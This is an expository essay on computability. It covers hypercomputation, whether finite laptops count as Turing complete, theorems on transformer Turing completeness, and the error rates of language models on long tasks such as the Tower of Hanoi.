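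### A box that claims to solve the halting problem

Suppose a company sells a sealed box with a keyboard and two lights. When a customer types in a program, the green light means that the program halts and the red light means that it runs forever. The customer tries a thousand programs whose behaviour is already known, and the box is right every time.

Some computable function agrees with all thousand answers, but so do uncountably many uncomputable ones, because the answers for the infinitely many other programs could be anything. Kripke's sceptic used a similar gap in the evidence to ask whether a woman was adding or quadding. Here we can't even tell from the answers whether the function is computable.

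Many of the box's answers are also hard to check. If we run a program and it halts, we learn whether the box was right. But running a program can never show that it will run forever, so a run can't confirm a red light or refute a green one. Suppose a customer in 1987 had typed in a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. Red would have been the right answer, but nobody could have been sure until mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s. If the box wrongly showed green only for programs that nobody can prove to run forever, no one would ever discover the error.

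*The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, presents this as an argument against machines that compute uncomputable functions. It argues that if no finite set of measurements can verify that the box works as advertised, nobody can know that it solves the halting problem. Shipman (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, had already answered a similar challenge on the same list. He said we could verify such a device the way we verify an ordinary computer, by deriving its behaviour from a physical theory that has passed experimental tests.

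In practice, this means opening the box. Suppose it contains a chip that runs each program for an hour and turns on the red light if the program hasn't halted by then. We know that this box computes a computable function, even if it answered all thousand test questions correctly. If the box is instead a radio link to Németi's traveller, and general relativity is true near the black hole, the red light is right for every program that runs forever, including those nobody has tried. The theory can cover untried programs because it describes how the parts behave, and the evidence for it can come from experiments on clocks and light that have nothing to do with halting. Similarly, we know what a relay of adders would write in the billionth column because we know how each adder responds to its digits.

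A reply to Shipman objected that evidence for a physical theory is never conclusive. A rival theory might agree with general relativity except that no clock can run more than 10<sup>1000</sup> times as fast as another. If that theory were true, the traveller could find out only whether a program halts within some enormous number of steps, which a Turing machine can also work out. No experiment anyone is likely to perform could distinguish the two theories. We might prefer general relativity because it doesn't need an arbitrary limit, but such reasons are less compelling than an experiment that refutes one of the theories, as another message to the list argued.

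This uncertainty doesn't make the belief unreasonable. One contributor asked whether people would reject the box's answers if others had used and checked them without finding an error. We also rely on theories of transistors when we trust a laptop with a sum nobody has done before. But a patient clerk could check any such sum, whereas there may be no way to check some of the red lights.

### Which parts are left to physics?

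Every function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, so if a box accepts only programs of up to a thousand characters, no experiment could show that it computes an uncomputable function. It would still be astonishing if engineers could keep building larger boxes to a single design, each accepting longer programs than the last, and all of them gave correct answers. Whether they can is an empirical question that depends on which physical processes exist and how reliably people can control them.

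Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold and super-bold theses are thoroughly empirical, while the modest thesis also depends on what counts as computing. They think nobody knows whether any of the three is true, and they know of no decisive evidence against them. If a usable machine went beyond Turing's limit, computer scientists would have to decide whether to call what it did computation. *The Church-Turing Thesis* suggests the term "neo-effective computation", but adds that the choice of word matters little. A convention about the name would not determine whether the traveller would come back with the right answer.

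## Can a finite machine be Turing complete?

A chip that solved the halting problem would do something no Turing machine can. An ordinary laptop seems to do less than a Turing machine, because its memory is fixed and a Turing machine's tape never runs out. Programmers still call laptops Turing complete, although they know that laptops run out of memory.

### Why a laptop must halt or repeat itself

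A machine with three bits of memory, counting every bit that can affect what it does next, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. If it receives no outside input, each state determines the next. If the machine is still running after eight steps, it has gone through a sequence of nine states, including the starting state. Only eight different states exist, so at least one must appear twice. The machine will do the same thing after the second appearance as after the first, so it will repeat the same loop forever.

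The same reasoning gives the general limit of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for a machine with *n* bits, which a commenter called β-redex stated under Noosphere89's post. In principle, we can therefore solve such a machine's halting problem by running it for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and seeing whether it has stopped. This doesn't conflict with Turing's proof that no machine solves the halting problem for every program, because the method always needs a bigger machine than the one it checks. Counting to 2<sup>*n*</sup> takes about *n* bits on top of the machine's own.

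A laptop with 16 gibibytes (GiB) of memory has 2<sup>37</sup> bits, or about 137 billion. The number of possible states is 2 to the power of 137 billion, a number with about 41 billion digits. Nobody could run the check for that many steps. Even for a machine with only 100 bits, it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

The argument assumes that nothing enters the laptop while it runs. Someone typing at the keyboard can keep it from repeating itself, but it remains a finite-state machine, and Kripke's example of multiplication shows what such machines can't do however much input they receive. The case is different if the laptop can store data elsewhere and retrieve it later. In their textbook *Computer Science*, Robert Sedgewick and Kevin Wayne grant that Turing machines are more powerful than real computers "in a technical sense", but add that a computer's memory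 is nearly limitless in practice if we include the internet. We would then have to count the internet's bits as well, and the total would be much larger but still finite.

### The same program on a bigger machine

Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, argues that sorting machines into finite and infinite ones is misleading. A Turing machine has used only finitely many squares at any moment, so it would compute the same functions if we gave it a short tape and added a square whenever the head reached the end. On his view, a universal machine needs a description, such as a table of instructions, that sets no limit on how much memory it may use, but it doesn't need infinite memory. He treats running out of atoms as a separate matter. He made the same case, with counting as his main example, in the essay that Noosphere89's post quotes and defends.

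Suppose a machine has to count the marks in a row and write the total in binary. A Turing machine can keep a running total on its tape. To add one, it starts at the right-hand end of the total and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it meets a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1. The same instructions let it count to 1,023 with room for ten digits and to 1,048,575 with room for twenty. A finite-state machine needs a separate state for each total. To raise its limit from 1,023 to 1,048,575, an engineer would have to add more than a million states.

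The ten-digit counter also has a limited number of states, and someone could list them all, so the two devices might behave identically for as long as they exist. They differ in what an engineer would have to change to make them count further.

Akhlaghpour also points out that finite-state machines are idealised too. One example is a machine that finds the remainder when a number is divided by 7. It can read the digits from left to right and remember only the remainder so far. At each digit, it multiplies that remainder by ten, adds the digit, and takes the remainder again. For 2026, it gets 2, 6, 6 and finally 3. Seven states are enough for numbers of any length, but a real device will wear out or lose power before it finishes reading a long enough number. If we fix a maximum length in advance, a look-up table could do everything the machine does. So if limited memory makes a laptop a mere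 finite-state machine, its limited lifetime seems to make it a mere look-up table.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "finite-state machine" is the physically accurate description. In ten years, at three billion steps a second, a laptop performs about 10<sup>18</sup> steps, enough to force a repeated state only in a machine with fewer than 60 bits. Anyone who says that a 16 GiB laptop must eventually repeat a state is also ignoring wear, and far more of it than a programmer who imagines a second memory chip. The LessWrong article *Large computer* makes the related point that a large enough finite computation is in practice as far out of reach as one that needs a machine more powerful than Turing's. Solving the laptop's halting problem by counting its steps would be a finite computation of that size.

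Akhlaghpour cares about the distinction because he thinks living cells may contain an undiscovered universal computer. In standard models of neural networks, the number of neurons is part of the description, so adding memory means describing a different network. But a strand of RNA can grow longer while the enzymes that edit it stay the same. He shows that a few simple editing rules would be enough for universal computation, though he has no experiment showing that cells compute this way. A biologist who calls every finite object a finite-state machine would have no reason to look for this difference, since brains and cells are both finite.

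### When adding memory doesn't help

The strongest objections in the LessWrong discussion came from the commenter jbash, who brought up the 6502, a processor used in home computers of the 1970s and 1980s. It selects a memory cell by setting each of 16 wires high or low, so it can distinguish only 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 cells, or 64 KiB. Adding another memory chip wouldn't raise this limit, because no pattern on the wires would select the new cells. A processor with 64-bit addresses has a similar limit of about 18 billion gigabytes.

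This limit comes from the processor's design, not from a shortage of atoms. By Akhlaghpour's own standard, a 6502 that keeps everything in directly addressed memory is not Turing complete. He goes too far in claiming that modern computers are Turing complete because every computable problem has a valid program in assembly code, the language closest to the processor's own instructions.

Noosphere89 replied that some assembly languages are Turing complete and that programmers can in any case use a language such as Lisp, whose rules set no limit on memory. jbash agreed about Lisp but not about any computer that runs it, since a program that keeps adding items to a list will eventually crash. A better argument for calling the 6502 Turing complete is that it could use a tape as a Turing machine does. A Turing machine moves one square at a time instead of using addresses, so its instructions don't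 need to get longer as the tape does. An engineer could connect a 6502 to a tape drive with commands to move the tape left, move it right, read a symbol and write one. A program well under 64 KiB could then imitate any Turing machine for as long as the tape lasted. jbash considers adding a tape reader to a modern processor and objects only that the tape would still be limited.

| Device | Effect of adding storage | What must change for it to go further |
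|---|---|---|
| Counter built as a table of 1,024 states | None | The table |
| 6502 with 64 KiB of ordinary memory | None | The processor's address wires |
| 6502 with a tape drive | The same program handles larger inputs | Only the length of the tape |

Some ways of adding storage soon become impossible even though no rule forbids them. In theory, a network with a fixed number of neurons can have unlimited memory if it stores a long string in the digits of a single quantity, such as a voltage. Akhlaghpour objects that a real device could store at most a few dozen bits this way, and that the slightest error in the equations describing such a network would produce a completely different system. Each extra bit halves the error the device can tolerate, whereas another metre of tape is about as easy to make as the last.

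### Which disagreements are about words?

People who agree about the physics still disagree about whether to call a finite machine universal. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025), which concerns a programmable machine for chemistry, accepts that the universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms and that nobody can build an infinite tape. It still treats finite machines as Turing machines because we can think of a procedure for extending their memory, and it considers the amount of memory in a particular machine unimportant. By contrast, *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* holds that physical resources are not even potentially unbounded.

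*Proof of Church's Thesis* (2012) shows that the two sides may differ only slightly. It counts machines with the same processor and different lengths of tape as equivalent, which is much the same as Akhlaghpour's idea. But it also holds that a universal machine with a finite tape "is not universal, because it is finite".

jbash accused Noosphere89 of playing "word games", and Noosphere89 eventually agreed that they were having something like a "definitional dispute". On the definition itself, jbash has the better case, because some computations that a Turing machine can carry out will never fit in a laptop with 16 GiB. However, programmers who call laptops Turing complete usually mean that the laptop's design would be universal if its memory could keep growing. If they say so, jbash has no reason to object to the claim, except perhaps that it is uninteresting.

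Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. A 6502's wiring determines whether it can use a second memory chip, but whether anyone could keep adding memory forever depends on physics. Noosphere89 thinks that an unlimited supply of atoms may be possible and that enough energy could provide as much memory, time and reliability as a computation needs. jbash doubts this and points out that a huge amount of energy in a tiny space forms a black hole.

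The blog essay *What's the difference between a computer and a rock?* reports that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport called that difference one of those "meaningless distinctions", like the one between being alive and not. Perhaps neither distinction is sharp. But people who disagree about whether a virus is alive can still agree that it can't reproduce outside a cell. Similarly, people who disagree about whether to call a computer "universal" can agree about what happens when someone plugs in more memory.

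### Tables and circuits

β-redex thought it would be more interesting to ask why Turing machines are such useful models of computers if none can exist. The suggested answer was that most real problems fit easily into the memory available, and that we can usually predict which ones won't.

Another reason for the idealisation is that it draws attention to how a machine is organised, which a list of its states doesn't show. A device that adds two 64-bit numbers has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle it could be a table with one row for each pair of numbers. It could also be a circuit that adds one column at a time and passes on the carry, using five logic gates per column.

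| Bits in each number | Rows in the table | Gates in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 40 |
| 16 | about 4 billion | 80 |
| 32 | about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 160 |
| 64 | about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 320 |

Writing the last table at a billion rows a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years, but the last circuit would fit many times over on a chip the size of a fingernail. Computability theory alone doesn't explain this difference, because both devices compute the same computable function.

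The circuit is small because it uses the same arrangement of gates in every column. Once we have proved that the arrangement handles one column correctly, we can prove that a row of any length adds correctly, and then apply the result to 64 columns or 128. Proving something about every length at once is often easier than checking a single large one. For the same reason, programmers write the same program for a laptop with 8 GiB of memory as for one with 16. Noosphere89 notes that if we built each program into a finite-state machine, we would have to throw the machine away whenever an input was too long for it.

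jbash's reply is that nobody will ever have unlimited resources, so a useful sense of "can" has to take the actual limits into account. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an attacker can perform only so many operations before a secret stops mattering. This is a good reason to calculate the actual limits as well, but it isn't a reason to give up the idealisation. Someone designing a cipher wants to know how much harder the attacker's task becomes with each bit added to the key, and someone using the cipher wants to know whether 128 bits are enough.

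### Growth rates need a choice of extension

Computer scientists would say that the number of gates in the adder grows linearly with the length of the numbers, and the number of rows in the table grows exponentially. These terms describe an endless sequence of larger and larger devices. A single 64-bit adder has 320 gates, but it has no growth rate. A list of four adders doesn't have one either, because we can continue any four gate counts with numbers that grow slowly or explosively.

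"Polynomial time" therefore means very little when applied to one finite machine, just as it did for looking up chess moves in a fixed list. Trying all the keys of a 128-bit cipher takes about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts, which counts as polynomial because any fixed number does. To say anything useful about how the running time grows, we have to imagine ciphers with longer and longer keys, and someone has to specify how those ciphers work.

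Different choices can lead to different answers. Ordinary chess has one board size, so to ask how hard it is in this sense, we have to extend it to larger boards with more pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that in one such extension, the time needed to work out who can force a win grows exponentially. But if we also limit the number of moves to some fixed power of the board's width, nobody has proved that the time must grow exponentially. Both games are reasonable extensions of chess, and the ordinary board doesn't determine which one we should study.

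The laptop also has more than one extension:

| What may grow | What the laptop becomes |
|---|---|
| The input only | A finite-state machine |
| The input, and the memory in proportion to it | A linear bounded automaton |
| The memory, whenever the program needs more | A Turing-complete machine |

*What's the difference between a computer and a rock?* considers the linear bounded automaton as a more realistic model of a computer, because the automaton's memory is finite. But that memory is as long as the input, which can be any length, so this model also allows more memory than any laptop has. All three rows describe endless extensions of the same object.

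Middelburg's *Taking the Finiteness of Computers into Account* (2019) proposes making such choices explicit. It challenges computer scientists to rebuild the theory of computability around infinite families of finite devices instead of single infinite devices. For a family of computers with given sizes of word, data memory and program memory, we could ask questions that the standard theory has no answer to, such as which changes a program can make to the data and what happens if the program memory shrinks.

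A family also needs a rule for building its members. If engineers could design each machine separately, they could give each one a different look-up table, and the family as a whole could solve problems that no Turing machine can, including the halting problem. Producing all the designs by a single mechanical procedure would rule this out. Akhlaghpour's requirement that the instructions stay the same while the memory grows provides one such procedure.

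Even among Turing-complete extensions, how fast the number of steps grows sometimes depends on how the memory is connected. To check whether a word reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape has to carry letters from one end to the other, and the number of steps grows with the square of the word's length. A machine that can jump straight to any cell needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the length, if we count each jump as one step. Both rates are polynomial, and both machines can compute the same functions. The choice of extension therefore affects how quickly a machine can compute a function more than whether it can compute it at all.

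### Does the shortest description settle it?

We might avoid choosing an extension by taking the most compact description of a machine and seeing how it continues. This works well for ruling out look-up tables. Describing a 16 GiB laptop as a finite-state machine would take one line for each of its 2<sup>137 billion</sup> states, while a description of the processor, plus the number of bits of memory (2<sup>37</sup>), would fit on an ordinary disk. The compact description separates the fixed processor from the repeating memory, which suggests extending the machine by adding memory.

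But the description also includes the number 2<sup>37</sup>. Leaving that number out would shorten the description by only a few characters and make it false about what happens when the memory is full. As with the 8-bit adder and ordinary addition, someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description.

Sometimes the alternative descriptions are equally compact. If a program on a 6502 tries to access the cell after number 65,535, the address wraps round to 0. We can describe its memory as a ring of 65,536 cells, which is short and exact but doesn't allow for more memory. The choice is even less clear for small devices. We can say that a two-input AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, or when at least two of them are. These rules are about equally short, but with a third input they would give different outputs whenever exactly two inputs are 1.

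Compactness can therefore rule out many descriptions of a machine and still leave more than one. The wiring rules out more, since it determines whether the processor could use extra memory. If it could, the choice to describe the memory as fixed or growing depends on what someone wants to know. A programmer who wonders whether her code will work on next year's laptop has a reason to describe the memory as growing. An engineer choosing a chip for a pacemaker has to know what it will do when its memory is full, so he needs a description with fixed memory.

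## What do proofs of Turing completeness and failures on long problems show about language models?

A laptop's processor and memory are separate parts, so we can ask what the same processor would do with more memory. It is less obvious which part of a language model would have to grow to give it more memory. Most current language models are *transformers*, neural networks that take a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) as input and score every token that might come next. A program picks a token, often the one with the highest score, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

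A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers and a fixed *precision*, the number of bits it uses for each value it calculates. It can usually read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its *context window*. Researchers have nevertheless proved many theorems that people summarise as "transformers are Turing complete". *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), labels this summary "too informal". The more precise version in the slides is that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine if it has a certain kind of attention, a way of marking positions, and intermediate steps.

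### Intermediate steps

A transformer that answers immediately passes a long question through no more layers than a short one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that nearly all known results place such transformers among circuits whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. A Turing machine can take more steps when a problem needs them, and so can a transformer if it writes a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate tokens, before its answer.

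In the usual proofs, each intermediate token records one step of the Turing machine: the state it enters, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. The tokens don't write out the tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct it. Suppose the head starts on square 0, and the first three tokens record moves to the right, right and left. The transformer adds up the moves to find that the head is on square 1. It then looks for the latest token that wrote on square 1, which is the second, and finds the symbol there. It looks up what the machine does next and outputs that step as the fourth token. To add up the moves and find the earlier token, the transformer uses *attention*, the operation by which it combines information from earlier tokens.

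Jorge Pérez and colleagues published the first proof of this kind in 2019, assuming that the network could calculate with exact fractions. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later adapted the method to the type of transformer used in today's chatbots, with a precision that grows slowly as the computation gets longer. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, explain that the network in this second proof finds the tape head by averaging the head's moves over all earlier tokens. After 1,000 steps, the average move is 0.012 if the head is on square 12 and 0.013 if it is on square 13. After a million steps, the averages for neighbouring squares differ by only a millionth, so the network needs more bits to tell them apart. Real models often round to 16 bits or fewer, and Brösamle and Eckstein say that rounding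 can break such constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

### Proofs with less precision

More recent proofs avoid this problem by letting something else grow. Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision and the number of parameters fixed and uses a longer context window when more memory is needed. The window works as a queue. At each step the transformer reads the oldest token, writes a new one at the other end, and drops the oldest. The Turing machine's tape circulates through the window as the transformer copies it with small changes. This is slow, because one step of the Turing machine may require a full pass over the tape. Apart from the window's length, the only thing that changes is how the network marks positions, which a formula adjusts as the window grows.

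Brösamle and Eckstein instead let the network itself grow, but so slowly that doubling the number of steps adds only a small, constant amount to its depth and width. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens. They also analyse transformers that after a while write out the current contents of the tape and continue from that summary alone, so the context window only has to be long enough for the tape, not the whole history.

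Many proofs also assume *hard attention*, which uses only the best-matching tokens. Real transformers use *softmax* attention, which gives some weight to every token. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that softmax transformers can be Turing complete if they can mark how far apart tokens are. But according to Brösamle and Eckstein, the number of tokens in this construction can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

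Most of these proofs build a different transformer for each Turing machine. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) describes a single transformer that computes different functions when only the prompt changes, which makes it more like Turing's universal machine. The paper acknowledges that practical models use softmax attention and limited context windows, and that proving such a transformer exists doesn't show that training would produce one.

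Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these theorems don't show Turing completeness. If longer inputs need a longer window or greater precision, the theorem describes a family of transformers, one for each input length, rather than any deployed model. They compare this to a family of circuits, such as adders for longer and longer numbers.

This criticism applies more strongly to some proofs than to others. If a proof requires the precision to grow, engineers must change how the whole network calculates. Li and Wang's parameters stay the same when the window gets longer, so lengthening it is closer to giving a 6502 a longer tape. But the formula for marking positions changes with the window, and someone has to supply the longer window.

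### A fixed model with a growing memory

Cui and colleagues also consider a fixed model with a fixed window. When the text becomes too long for the window, another program, which they call the *context manager*, must decide what the model reads next. If the context manager can run Python code, the whole system is Turing complete whatever the model does, much as the man who translated for his wall could play chess without the wall. They therefore consider only managers that perform simple, fixed operations, such as moving the window along by one token.

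If the manager prompts the model for a short summary whenever the window fills up, and then discards the text that the summary replaces, the system can store only as much as fits in the window, so it is a finite-state machine. Cui and colleagues point out that such a system can't check additions of every length when the two numbers and their sum are written one after another. Kripke's two-state machine could add numbers of any length, but it received both numbers together, one column at a time. So whether a finite-state machine can handle additions of every length depends on how the numbers are arranged.

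Another kind of manager keeps all the text in a queue. At each step, the model reads the first few tokens, and the manager removes the first one and adds the model's new token to the end. Since each step removes one token and adds at most one, the text never grows, and the system is as powerful as a linear bounded automaton. If the model may add up to two tokens per step, the text can grow without limit, and a suitable system of this kind is universal.

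Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, applied this idea to a real model. They proved that a system of 2,027 rules, each determining what to add to the queue, can simulate a universal Turing machine. They then tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a suitable prompt, could follow such rules, and concluded that the prompted model with this queue is a general-purpose computer.

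Their argument resembles the one about building long sums from single columns. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and its input needs to contain only the prompt and the symbols the current rule concerns, we can check every rule separately. Finitely many checks then cover computations of any length, as long as the hardware doesn't fail and the queue has room to grow. But a table with 2,027 lines could replace the model. The result shows that the model can follow simple rules reliably, while the queue provides the unlimited memory.

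*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without such help, no transformer with fixed precision can correctly answer every one of the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which all have different answers. This holds even if the transformer can read inputs of any length and write any number of intermediate steps. In a long enough input, rounding makes the position marks repeat and turns very small attention weights into zeros. The result doesn't contradict Li and Wang, because they adjust the way positions are marked as the window grows.

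Qiao and colleagues also consider transformers with unlimited precision. They show that changing one earlier token in an input of length *n* changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*n*, where *L* is the number of layers. For a fixed number of layers, this bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. But changing one digit in a long calculation should often change the answer. So if the highest-scoring token must always lead by some fixed margin, the transformer will fail on some long calculations. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing complete without that requirement.

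They also prove that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic perfectly. "Perfectly" here covers inputs of every length, so a model could fail this test and still correctly answer every sum that anyone will ever type.

Qiao and colleagues then build an *agent*, a system that repeatedly calls models with a shared memory. One model decides whether to continue, another works out the next step, and simple tools update the memory. They prove that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that does the same computation with fixed precision.

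The table compares the assumptions. In it, *t* is the number of steps the Turing machine takes and *s* is the number of squares it uses.

| Proof | Precision | Context | Tokens or rounds | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Exact fractions | Grows with *t* | About *t* | None |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows with log *t* | Grows with *t* | About *t* | None |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | No limit | A queue that can grow |
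| Li and Wang | Fixed | Grows with *s* | About *t* × *s* | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Grows with *t* | Exponential in *t* | Exponential in *t* | None |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Nearly fixed, but the network grows with log *s* | Grows with *s* | About *t* | None |
| Qiao and colleagues, agents | Fixed for each machine | The whole memory | At most *t* + 1 rounds | Grows with *t* |

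Something grows in every row of the table. Akhlaghpour calls laptops Turing complete but considers such claims about transformers misleading. In *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), a blog post that he has since updated, he writes that as of October 2024 nobody had shown that the ordinary transformer is Turing complete without add-ons. He also withdrew an earlier argument that transformers can't be Turing complete because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. That argument would apply equally to laptops. His remaining objection is about which parts belong to the transformer. This distinction matters less to someone who buys a model together with a program that stores and retrieves text than to someone comparing network designs.

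### The Tower of Hanoi

A system that could in principle carry out any computation may still fail to carry out a particular one correctly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, we move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the nine back onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves for *n* disks, or 1,023 for ten.

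*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used puzzles like this one because researchers can make them harder without changing the rules. It varied the number of disks and, in other puzzles, the number of checkers, blocks or travellers crossing a river. It compared pairs of similar models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, only one of which writes a long chain of thought. On easy puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well as the others or better. On medium puzzles, the chain of thought helped. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero, which the paper describes as a fundamental limitation.

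*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus according to its acknowledgements, argued that the experiments didn't separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to write out a long answer. It said the scoring could overlook both limits on how much a model can write and the fact that some puzzles have no solution. If each move takes ten tokens and a model can write 64,000 tokens, it has room for the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one, however well it understands the puzzle. In one classic river-crossing puzzle, six couples can't all get across in a boat that holds three people, so marking a model wrong for failing to get them across wouldn't measure its reasoning.

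The reply recommended accepting solutions in other forms. A program for the Tower of Hanoi needs only a few lines, because moving a stack consists of moving a smaller stack, then one disk, then the smaller stack again. A model that writes this program has given a method that works for any number of disks. But that doesn't show that the model could carry out the method itself, so someone testing whether a model can follow a long procedure has good reason to ask for the moves. A limit on output also can't explain a wrong move near the start of a list.

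### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and that errors are independent and never corrected. It solves a ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, with probability 0.999<sup>1,023</sup>, or about 36%. With nine disks the chance is 60%, and with twelve it is less than 2%. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, because it roughly doubles the number of moves. So even a small, constant error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks.

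*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which has 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. The system used a separate call to a model for each move and collected answers until one was ahead of the others by a chosen number of votes, *k*. It also discarded responses that showed signs of being unreliable.

We can work out why voting helps so much if we assume that votes are independent and that there are only two candidate answers. Voting ends when one answer is *k* votes ahead. If we take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins and swap the right and wrong votes, we get a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with *k* more wrong votes and *k* fewer right ones than the original. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, a right vote is 999 times as likely as a wrong one, so the right answer is 999<sup>*k*</sup> times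 as likely to win as the wrong answer.

| Disks | Moves | One answer per move | First to lead by 2 | First to lead by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Effectively 0 | 35% | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of three takes slightly more than three calls per move on average. For a task 999 times as long, raising the required lead, *k*, by one keeps the chance of success about the same.

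The million-step paper says that without such help, the reliability of language models is fundamentally limited, because even a tiny error rate makes failure almost certain after enough steps. The same is true of a laptop whose memory occasionally flips a bit, so engineers add circuits that detect and correct errors. A model's reliability likewise depends on whether we can correct its errors. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a wrong move were the model's most common answer in some position, more votes would make that mistake more certain.

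The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction round the pegs. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each move therefore depends on very little information. Dividing a software project or a legal argument into a million such steps would be much harder, and whoever did it might have to solve much of the problem in the process.

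### A correct method with slips, or a different function?

If a model fails at a ten-disk puzzle, we could say that it follows the right method and sometimes slips, or that it correctly follows another method, as Kripke's sceptic would suggest. The two descriptions can lead to different predictions. A model that slips at random once in a thousand moves will solve the nine-disk puzzle in about 60% of attempts. A model whose method goes wrong at the 500th move will solve every eight-disk puzzle, which has 255 moves, and no nine-disk puzzle, which has 511. Both will nearly always fail with twelve disks, so a score of zero at that size doesn't help us choose between the descriptions. To do that, we need to know where the first error occurs and whether it occurs there again on repeated attempts.

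The way models choose tokens complicates repeating the test. If the program picks at random among the likely tokens, the same question can get different answers, so the model doesn't compute a single function from questions to answers. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) call it a category error to compare language models directly with Turing machines, because a language model defines a probability for every string. If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, the model does compute a function, but its mistakes are repeatable and are part of that function.

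A mistake that a model makes repeatedly can still be a slip and not a sign that it follows a different rule. Suppose the model makes a wrong move in one position, but makes the right one if we rename the pegs or add a blank line to the prompt. A rule that required the wrong move would have to mention blank lines, and we would need a similar exception for each other mistake. It is better to describe the model as following the usual method but being easily disturbed, because that helps us predict more of what it will do next. If the model makes the same mistake however we word the prompt, it is more plausible that it follows a different rule.

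The million-step run supports the first description for single moves. If the model's most likely answer in any position had been a wrong move, voting would normally have selected it, unless the system had discarded those answers as unreliable. But the same model might use a worse method if it had to produce the whole list of moves by itself.

Breaking a task into steps can also show what kind of mistake a model makes. Qiao and colleagues tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The model either worked through the whole expression in a single response or was part of an agent that did one operation at a time. Given 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3, the agent first chooses the minus sign, calculates 4, and writes it back into the expression. It repeats this process with the next operator until one number is left. The tools that read and write the expression do no arithmetic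 and give no hints.

At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the single response by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it was sometimes less accurate, because each extra call is another chance to fail. For GLM-4.5-Air, overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 83.4%, and mathematical failures fell from 341 to 126. Sixty of those 126 came from doing operations in the wrong order and 66 from miscalculating a step. The single responses' failures couldn't be broken down this way from their final answers.

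The errors in the order of operations are more interesting here. Someone who always works from left to right will get 16 for 2 + 2 × 4. That person is computing a definite function, which some cheap calculators are designed to compute. If the model's 60 errors all fitted this pattern, we would have some reason to say that it was computing a different function, but if they were scattered, it would be more natural to call them slips. We can't tell which is the case from the number of errors alone.

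Brösamle and Eckstein's experiments suggest that the length of a computation often matters less than how much the model has to keep track of. They trained small transformers to solve difficult Sudokus by a standard search method, in which the solver guesses and goes back if the guess fails. A six-layer model learned to do this well if it could write summaries of the solver's position. Without summaries, models of the same size failed on searches that took many thousands of tokens. Adding two layers solved the problem, whereas raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

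They then trained a larger model with summaries on puzzles whose solutions took at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which needed between one and nine million tokens. If its failures were independent slips, it made at most about one uncorrected error in 12 million tokens. The result shows that a transformer doesn't have to fail after a few thousand steps, but we can't infer from it how reliable a chatbot is, because this model had been trained for one task.

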